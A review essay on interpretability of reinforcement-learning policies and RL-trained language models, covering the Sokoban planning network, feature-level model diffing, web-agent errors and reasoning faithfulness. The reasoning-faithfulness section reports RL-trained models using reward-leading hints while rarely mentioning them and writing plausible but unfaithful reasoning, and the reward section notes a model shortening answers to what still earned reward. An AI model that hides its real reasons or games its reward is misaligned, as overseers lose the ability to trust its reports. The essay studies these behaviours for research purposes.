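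One reply is that Nanda asked whether agents ever form plans without being built to do so, and a single clear case is enough to answer that. Small networks also let researchers check an explanation in detail, as they did by changing the numbers at the walls. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, and they cite work by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The objection therefore does not undermine the claim that learned plans exist, but it is strong against anyone who expects every capable agent to have them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which follows up on the cheese study using keys, locks and a gem, likewise calls replication in other environments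 and architectures the most critical target for future work.

Studying larger networks is also difficult because of the labour involved, since people inspected all 96 of DRC's channels by hand. AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The teams had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' paper, but on average they recovered 8.33 of its 11 main findings. The underlying models may have seen the paper in training, but other systems built on the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The teams were better at probing for concepts than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the finding that the network plans from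 both ends.

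## What reinforcement learning changes inside language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token or a whole tool call, such as a web search. After a tool call, part of the next state comes from outside the model, such as the text of a web page. The reward usually comes at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

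A model that only predicts text already has the closed loop described earlier. Reinforcement learning adds the other two differences from supervised learning: the model's own answers become its training data, and the value of a token depends on what the model will write next. A common objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

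where $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one before reinforcement learning. Some algorithms set $\beta$ to zero.

A language model has already learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers can examine the same network before and after. They can also give a copy more supervised training, or supervised fine-tuning, and compare the results. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls this kind of comparison model diffing. Game-playing agents usually start from random weights, so they have no earlier version worth studying.

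### A fixed dictionary of features

Most of these comparisons use sparse autoencoders. A single activation in a language model rarely has one clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder describes a whole list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step scores thousands of features and keeps the $k$ highest scores. The second rebuilds the activations from those features, and training makes the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the originals $x$. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require them to choose a concept in advance. But the features can change when training starts from a different random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*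 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's known problems.

This instability makes it hard to follow a feature through training, because feature 500 in one autoencoder does not correspond to feature 500 in another. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by fitting one autoencoder per layer to activations pooled from every stage of training.

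Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They trained it on maths problems for 600 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and the model had put it in a box or between answer tags. For each of 12,288 features in layer 27, they measured how much its average activation changed between the first and last stages.

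Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that became more active responded mostly to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that became less active responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. They scored the answers strictly, requiring the right format, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format:

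| Model | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient | Used the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The original model often found the answer but didn't present it in the required format. Adding a few features corrected this about as well as 600 steps of training. The gain in lenient accuracy could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (20% to 36% for the original model and 23% to 40% for the trained model).

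According to the abstract, adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the figure calculated from the strict scores in the table is more than 100%. The abstract also mentions a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but the paper includes no results for it, so that question remains open.

### Better answers or better presentation

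Longer training improved more than the format, since lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with prompting the original model with a few worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the examples raised the model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far short of the 61.4% reached with reinforcement learning. Prompting could therefore provide most of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier problems but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

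For another model, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that it failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 at least once when it had 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce. The test checks only final answers, so some attempts may have reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

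A separate group of features seems to be involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the original model's. Examining activations at a single token can show which features are active, but not whether they will stay active for the next hundred tokens.

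The autoencoder also leaves just over half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could miss important changes. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive.

### The same problems with two kinds of training

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of two base models on the same maths problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. They then tested all the copies on other subjects. The larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before this training, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

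To compare the copies, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once. Each feature has a vector for each model, and a feature whose vector is long in one model and close to zero in another is specific to the first. Supervised fine-tuning added many features specific to the new model and removed some of the old ones. Reinforcement learning kept most of the original features and added few.

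Both studies found that reinforcement learning makes limited changes, but they differ on timing. Du and colleagues found that 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Shi and colleagues found that the 50 most distinctive features kept changing until near the end of reinforcement learning, whereas those from supervised fine-tuning settled early. The methods may explain part of this difference. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each stage, and they note that separate crosscoders may learn different features. Reinforcement learning also produces less distinctive features, so small errors could easily change which ones rank in the top 50.

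Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that they say control generalisation. They tested these on questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. Amplifying the features made the base model answer between 12.5% and 55.6% of these questions correctly. The base model's starting score was zero only because of how the questions were selected, and random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%. The smaller gains are therefore weak evidence that these features control generalisation, unless amplifying random features has a clearly weaker effect.

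### Few changed weights, many affected connections

Reinforcement learning also seems to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got a nearly identical model.

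Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that much of this apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. In bfloat16, the usual format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so smaller updates can disappear in rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change, even though this could be a large change to a very small weight. Using a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. But most of the apparent sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to survive rounding.

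Even a small share of changed weights may be too many to interpret. Reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights unchanged, but the other 14% is still more than 90 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across almost all layers of the models they examined. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that features changed most in late layers, because the effects of small changes in early layers can add up by the time they reach later ones.

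Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads added during supervised fine-tuning accumulated and stayed in use, while reinforcement learning activated only a few, many of which dropped out as the reward changed. Tests of whether such heads matter gave mixed results. Disabling the "reasoning heads" of a small model trained on another model's answers lowered its score on a 30-question competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In a larger model, a similar intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

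Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, describe a much broader effect. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to an answer. After reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, connections generally contributed more, and the contributions were spread more evenly. The exceptions included one pair of models on college maths, where the average contribution fell in three of four settings. A limited change to features could still affect many connections, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Du and colleagues.

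None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reward. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, both copies saw the same problems, but one imitated a teacher's complete solutions and the other received rewards for its own. Mukherjee and colleagues think the source of the text explains most of the sparsity. They found similarly sparse changes after supervised fine-tuning on good answers sampled from the model itself. If they are right, some of what looks like an effect of reinforcement learning comes from training a model on its own output.

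### Learning to call tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model it compares and shares the rest. The trained model named a suitable tool in 19% of prompts. Multiplying the activation of one reserved feature by 32 raised this by 65 percentage points in a test with 40 prompts.

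The most distinctive reserved features responded more to the template of a tool call than to the general idea of using a tool. In this they resemble the formatting features that Du and colleagues found. Shportko and colleagues amplified the feature only in the trained model, so the result doesn't show that amplifying it would enable the original model to call tools. Even without amplification, replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's imperfect reconstruction raised the model's score from 19% to 50.1% on average, perhaps because the reconstruction removed noise.

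### Reward models and longer-term plans

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda asked what the reward models behind language models have learned. Researchers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, one that a person preferred and one they rejected. The model scores each answer, and the formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects converts the two scores into the probability of the preferred answer. Training raises that probability. The reward model is therefore a supervised model, so this part of the system has correct labels and a fixed dataset.

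Recent work has mostly built new reward models that are easier to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model so researchers can trace each score to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from selected features of an existing language model. On a truthfulness test, four of its top ten features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another of the ten responded to joking and pranks. These labels suggest what the score depends on, but they don't show what the reward models used to train other systems have learned.

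Understanding the reward is also not enough to understand the policy. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the reward was fully readable, since it required only a correct answer in the right format. On the training problems, the model's responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the answer, which still earned the reward. On new problems, it kept writing solutions of normal length.

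Nanda also asked whether models trained with human feedback contain circuits for longer-term planning. The clearest planning circuit is still the one in the small Sokoban network. The studies of language models above measured what training changed, not whether the models plan. Evidence that ordinary language models plan doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds to that planning.

### Buttons that don't exist

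Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe a language model that browses the web as a policy $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current page and $h_t$ is what the agent retains from earlier steps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, with a list of the possible actions on each page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the model chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

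A linear probe could often predict these errors before the model wrote the first token of its action. Given an invalid action and a valid one, the probe would rank the invalid one as riskier about 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. Those rates would reduce the number of invalid actions per 1,000 from 326 to about 96. If errors were independent, the chance of completing ten steps without one would rise from about 2% to 36%. But an action counts as valid if it exists on the page, even if it doesn't help with the task.

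The probe's direction lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions. Pretrained sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that explained the errors. Aghzal and colleagues also tried strengthening some attention heads and weakening some of the other layers, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Finding a direction that predicts and even changes a decision therefore may not explain what caused the decision.

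### When the input changes at every step

Researchers often use activation patching to look for the activations that cause a model's answer. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the same sentence about the Colosseum. They then copy activations from one run into the other to find which ones change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The method depends on the two inputs matching in every other respect.

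On a live website, that match lasts for one action at most, because a different click leads to a different page and the next prompt contains a different history. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the action the agent had chosen from its list, the agent made an invalid choice in only 38% of cases. The two runs were no longer comparable after that step.

An agent can also get the information for a decision from different places. Damaging the agent's internal representation of the action list changed its choice when the list was the only source. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same action before and could recover it from its history. A test at one step could therefore show no effect from the list, even though the agent had read it three pages earlier.

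A method built for one fixed input therefore has no matching case to compare against, and it can miss causes from earlier steps. It also can't show whether a correction at one step helps the agent finish the task. In the Sokoban studies, researchers could replay the same puzzle and follow a changed plan to the end. Researchers studying web agents could get some of the same control by using saved copies of websites.

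### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Engineers often train these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, without using rewards. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, searched two of these models for neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up". In a simulator, activating the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 28% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. The effect varied widely and was slightly negative in at least one comparison.

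Some tools for interpreting language models transfer less easily to models that control robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that researchers can check a language model's intermediate layers by translating them into its output words. A robot outputs movements, which aren't readable in the same way. Probes do transfer, although a robot may not act on the information they detect. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that probes could identify what an instruction referred to with over 99% accuracy, and therefore concluded that the fault under study arose later, where the model chooses its movements.

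### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models trained for reasoning write out a chain of steps before they answer. The steps are in ordinary language, and the model takes them as input when it writes the answer. They still don't solve the interpretability problem, because the model can also work out an answer internally and write steps that merely sound plausible. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) calls a chain faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a chain as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes through the written steps instead of going around them.

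Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes written reasoning more faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing a step changed the answer and how often a single step was enough to recover it. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and at most 2% were enough alone. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were necessary. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. However, Grok-4's reasoning mode was less faithful than its ordinary mode when it judged the sentiment of a text.

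Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints that led to a reward, yet the models mentioned those hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Of Chains and Gains* cites studies in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the chain of reasoning short. It also cites a study in which models trained for reasoning were less likely to follow a deliberately corrupted step. This last result is ambiguous, because a model may ignore a corrupted step if it doesn't use the chain or if it notices the mistake.

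These findings can all be true because they come from tests of different things. Suppose a model recommends an insulin dose and writes, "Glucose is 12 mmol/L, so the dose should go up." Deleting that sentence changes the dose, so the step is necessary. But a note in the prompt saying that the senior doctor prefers high doses may also have influenced the model, even though the model never mentions it. Deleting written steps can't reveal that influence. To detect it, someone has to suspect the note and check whether removing it from the prompt changes the dose.

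Even a completely faithful chain of thought is not an interpretable policy in the sense used here, because it explains only one answer. It is like a record of one patient's treatment, whereas a small decision tree for dosing also shows how the next patient would be treated. The written steps are also actions, and the chain doesn't explain why the network produced those steps rather than others.

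## Why policies have received less interpretability research

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin et al., 2022) says the field had attracted "considerable attention in recent years", while Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) wrote that, compared with work on supervised models, it had "not yet received an equal amount of attention". Both can be right, since the field can grow fast and still be much smaller than interpretability research on supervised models. The growth is fairly well documented, but nobody seems to have measured the gap, and most explanations for it are guesses.

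### Counting papers

Milani and colleagues found 92 published papers that dealt with a single agent and stated explainability or interpretability as a goal. Saulières, whose selection ended in 2024, counted 238. Some of the increase is because Saulières also included preprints and work on several agents.

The dates of the 89 works that Saulières lists as readable policies, either trained directly or distilled, show when this part of the field took off:

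| Year | Up to 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 11 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The apparent sharp drop after 2021 is probably an artefact, because Saulières drew heavily on 12 earlier surveys, five of which had come out by 2022 and couldn't include later work.

In the paper that announced the InterpPol workshop, Kohler and colleagues counted Google Scholar articles with "interpretable reinforcement learning" or "explainable reinforcement learning" in the title and found a growing number. But a title search misses many relevant papers, including the VIPER paper, the study of the CoinRun network and the study of chess concepts in AlphaZero.

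None of these counts covers supervised models, so they can't establish how large the gap is. Krajna and colleagues say that most articles on explainability concern supervised learning and "very few" concern reinforcement learning, but they don't give numbers. Even a good count would need to be compared with reinforcement learning's share of machine learning research. If a tenth of interpretability papers dealt with policies, that would suggest neglect only if reinforcement learning made up more than a tenth of machine learning research. The surveys agree that there is less work on policies, but it is still unknown whether there is less than expected given the size of reinforcement learning research.

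### Counting venues

Kohler and colleagues found only one earlier venue devoted to explaining reinforcement learning agents, a workshop called XAI4DRL. Work on the topic was scattered, so they organised InterpPol to build a research community with shared definitions. They also hoped to draft a position paper on standards at InterpPol, and planned an open discussion group and a series of online seminars.

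The one-day InterpPol workshop had four invited talks and 14 short ones, and brought together people who rarely cite one another. The topics included object-centric Atari games, concept bottlenecks, walking robots that follow logical rules, doctors' eye movements as they use an agent's advice, and sparse autoencoders for chess-playing agents. The workshop's website, RLC (2024), describes only that one edition, so InterpPol may not have become a regular event.

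Related meetings followed under other names. Lelis (2025) invited papers for two workshops on writing policies and other parts of agents as programs, one at the Reinforcement Learning Conference and one at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The ICML workshop, *Programmatic Representations for Agent Learning* (2025), listed interpretability among its aims, with generalisation, efficiency and safety. Asadi (2025) announced the second edition of a special session on explaining sequential decisions, including interpretable reinforcement learning, at the 2026 XAI World Conference in Brazil. Tulli (2026) invited work on reinforcement learning to a workshop on explainable planning in Dublin.

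Researchers working on interpretable reinforcement learning have had a venue each year since 2024, usually as part of a broader event. Papers on the topic also appear at general events. For example, *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, which builds a policy from a small number of linear ones, was on the programme of a general explainable AI workshop at NeurIPS before its lead author presented it at InterpPol.

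Venue counts are a poor measure of interest in a topic. ICML (2026) had 44 workshops, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, so a topic can lack a workshop simply because its proposal was rejected.

### Difficulty

Krajna and colleagues give the most direct explanation for the shortage of papers, attributing it to the credit assignment problem, delayed rewards and data that aren't independent. The comparison with supervised learning showed that these difficulties are real, but Krajna and colleagues offer no evidence that these problems kept researchers away.

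In *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda also predicted that reinforcement learning systems would be harder to reverse engineer than other networks, with "a lot of rabbit holes and weird anomalies". Nanda rated the difficulty of these problems on a gentler scale, so one marked as moderate would probably be harder than a problem with the same mark in another area. Nanda, whose expertise is in language models rather than reinforcement learning, made this forecast in January 2023.

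The difficulty of interpreting policies seems more likely to slow progress than to keep people from trying. Much of the work on policies also avoids the difficult part. A saliency map for one action can be made without accounting for delayed rewards, and existing probing methods worked on AlphaZero without changes.

Contextual bandits would be a better test of whether policies have received less research mainly because they are harder to explain, since bandits' choices are about as easy to explain as predictions. If difficulty were the main reason, researchers should have studied bandits about as thoroughly as classifiers, relative to how widely people use each. A count of interpretability papers on bandits would help settle this, but none of the surveys provides one.

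### Missing standards

Another explanation is that a field without agreed definitions or tests can't build on its own results. The lack of definitions that Kohler and colleagues noted affects how researchers test explanations. Milani and colleagues found tests on anything from toy control tasks to hospital data, which makes results hard to compare. They knew of only one benchmark with a principled way for people to compare agents, and it was designed for tasks whose rewards are hard to define, not for interpretability.

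Two kinds of benchmark have been proposed. One would compare explanations of the same type, such as decision trees, on standard tasks. At least the simple tasks should have an optimal policy that a tree can represent, so that a method's failure to find it would be informative. The other would compare explanations of any type by how well they serve a given purpose, such as helping users predict an agent's behaviour.

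Progress in evaluating explanations has been slow. In Milani and colleagues' sample, 12 of 49 papers (24%) included a user study, as did 55 of 238 (23%) in Saulières' larger collection. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark with shared environments and measures of fidelity, stability and computing time, but it covers only methods that rank input features.

Good data show that standards are missing, but it is much less clear that this explains the gap, because mechanistic interpretability research on other models has expanded rapidly without them. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that mechanistic interpretability still had no widely accepted benchmarks, and that researchers judge different methods by incompatible measures. The causation could also run the other way, since a small field has fewer people to build benchmarks and less reason to agree on them.

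### The cost of training agents

Researchers can download a trained image classifier, but they may have to train an agent themselves, which can require a simulator, millions of episodes and a favorable random seed. Mania and colleagues' search for linear policies, for example, succeeded with only 20% of seeds on one simulated robot. Researchers with small budgets may therefore prefer to study classifiers.

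This explanation is mostly inference. The closest thing to direct support is Nanda's warning to newcomers that even training a small AlphaZero-style agent for tic-tac-toe would be hard, and that training a toy language model with human feedback would be "a massive slog" before any interpretation could begin.

But researchers can interpret agents that others have trained. Leela Chess Zero is open source, the CoinRun researchers published their network, and Kohler and colleagues distilled their 40,000 policies from experts in a public collection. Language models cost far more to train than Atari agents, yet researchers study them intensively because companies and universities release the trained models.

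The need to collect new episodes explains the shortage of readable policies better than it explains the shortage of research on finished ones. Training a readable policy directly requires new episodes throughout the search, but researchers can explain a finished policy, or examine its internals, without collecting most of them.

### Who needed explanations

For years, classifiers made or informed decisions about loans, bail and medical diagnoses, while the best-known policies played games and moved simulated robots. A bank may have to explain to an applicant why it refused a loan, but nobody has to explain why a policy lost a game of Pong. Legal and commercial demand for explanations therefore probably favoured classifiers.

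The legal part of this argument has some support. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Krajna and colleagues read it as giving people a right not to be subject to purely automatic decisions and, if they have consented to one, a right to an explanation and to challenge the result. They attribute part of the interest in explainable AI to the regulation, and point to the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act as a further source of pressure.

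Counterfactual explanations, such as the income at which a loan would have been approved, are the kind most useful to the person affected. Gajcin and Dusparic found them "extensively researched" for supervised models but rare for agents. Weak demand could explain this gap if few members of the public had to live with a policy's decisions, but this is an inference. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the gap to technical differences between the two settings, and neither they nor Krajna and colleagues argue that weak demand held back research on policies.

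Evidence about the deployment of reinforcement learning is limited. According to *Workshop on Practical Insights into RL for Real Systems* (2025), it had succeeded in video games and language processing, while established methods still ran systems such as supply chains and power grids. This statement comes from a call to use reinforcement learning in such systems, not from an industry survey.

The argument's main weakness is that it may be circular, since low deployment could be both a cause and an effect of the research gap. Milani and colleagues say that the difficulty of verifying and predicting an agent's behaviour often hampers its use in the real world. If so, hospitals and grid operators avoid policies partly because they can't understand them, and the resulting lack of users weakens demand for research that would make policies understandable.

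Demand can also come from funders. Milani and colleagues trace the rise of interest in explaining agents to an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme first focused on supervised learning, then broadened to other tasks, including reinforcement learning. The increase from 8 readable-policy works in 2018 to 20 in 2019 fits this account, but it fits the arrival of the GDPR just as well, and deep reinforcement learning was also growing at the time.

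### Borrowed methods

Researchers could apply explanation methods for classifiers to policies almost unchanged, because a policy maps an input to an output at each step. If the results looked reasonable, they had little incentive to develop methods for explaining decisions over time.

Counts of published work support this reason better than most of the others. Of the 46 works in Milani and colleagues' main table, 24 relate single actions to features of the current state, 13 use the training process or parts of the task, such as its rewards, and only 9 describe long-term behaviour. They also say that a large portion of the techniques come from supervised learning.

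Saulières' counts seem to show the opposite, with almost twice as many works on whole policies as on single actions. This is largely because Saulières classifies a readable policy as an explanation of the whole policy, whereas Milani and colleagues group it with explanations of single actions. Without the readable policies, Saulières' two groups are almost equal. Works that explain a sequence of actions are scarce under both schemes. Saulières attributes this scarcity to the example set by work on classifiers, but doesn't test the idea.

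Borrowing methods from supervised learning explains which questions researchers asked about policies better than it explains why they published so few papers. Ready-made methods are easy to apply to a new kind of model, so borrowing them ought to have produced more papers on policies. But it also made the remaining problems easy to overlook. Researchers published claims about agents based on saliency maps for years before Atrey and colleagues tested such claims experimentally.

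### Language models as the default subject

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have developed and tested the methods in their survey mostly on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Many standard techniques rely on parts that other networks lack, such as attention heads. The study of circuits began with convolutional networks, which process images and are used in many game-playing agents, but large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks remain limited. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step as the Sokoban agent does, raise questions that research on transformers hasn't addressed, including how a network stores and updates information over time.

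In a post, Nanda warned people entering the field that reinforcement learning was plausibly "a bad starter project", partly because there was less earlier work to build on. Nanda hadn't seen much work on reinforcement learning and named two main papers that tried to reverse engineer such systems, on AlphaZero and CoinRun. The software Nanda recommended worked immediately with GPT-style language models but had to be adapted for other models.

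Nanda cautioned in the post that it was not a comprehensive literature review, and disclosed being unfamiliar with the field and knowing both papers' lead authors. Dozens of papers on readable policies and saliency maps for agents had already appeared by the end of 2022. The work Nanda hadn't seen was mechanistic, so the advice is good evidence about only that part of the field.

Such advice can also prolong the shortage of papers and good tools it describes, because newcomers who avoid the area won't contribute either. Nanda tried to counteract this by publishing the list of problems and telling readers who were excited about the area to go ahead.

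Interest in language models mainly explains why mechanistic researchers did not turn to game-playing and robotic agents after 2022. It can't explain how the gap began, because two 2022 papers, one by Krajna and colleagues and one by Gajcin and Dusparic, already described the gap when comparing policies with supervised models in general. The shift in attention also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since image classifiers lost attention to language models too.

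### What has changed by 2026

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training widely used language models, and two of the reasons policies have received less interpretability research no longer apply to these models. Millions of people use them directly, so demand for explanations is no longer weak. Tools built for transformers also work on them, so researchers could use existing sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to compare language models before and after reinforcement learning.

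Barez and colleagues point out that many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of the many small networks in a layer. Copying activations from one run into another can change which experts the later layers use, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the copied activations changed the answer directly or by changing the choice of experts.

Training cost is now less of an obstacle to examining language models, because developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It is still an obstacle to experiments that must repeat the training with a different reward. The lack of accepted standards affects research on every kind of model. The difficulty of explaining long sequences matters more now that language models browse websites and use tools.

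Much less has changed for policies that aren't language models. A team that wants a readable policy for choosing insulin doses gains little from better sparse autoencoders. It still has to find a small decision tree that performs well, test it without harming patients and persuade a hospital to use it. The old explanations, especially that few policies are deployed and that searching for readable ones is difficult, remain plausible for these policies.

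Whether policies are still neglected therefore depends on which studies are counted. Policies might now receive a great deal of attention if every study of a language model trained with reinforcement learning is included. Saulières' selection stops in 2024, and Kohler and colleagues' title search would miss most of these studies because few call their subject interpretable or explainable reinforcement learning.

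Borrowing may be the hardest habit to break. Many of the new studies examine a language model's activations at one token, much as earlier studies examined an agent's state at one step. Du and colleagues' work on arithmetic features showed that this can be misleading.
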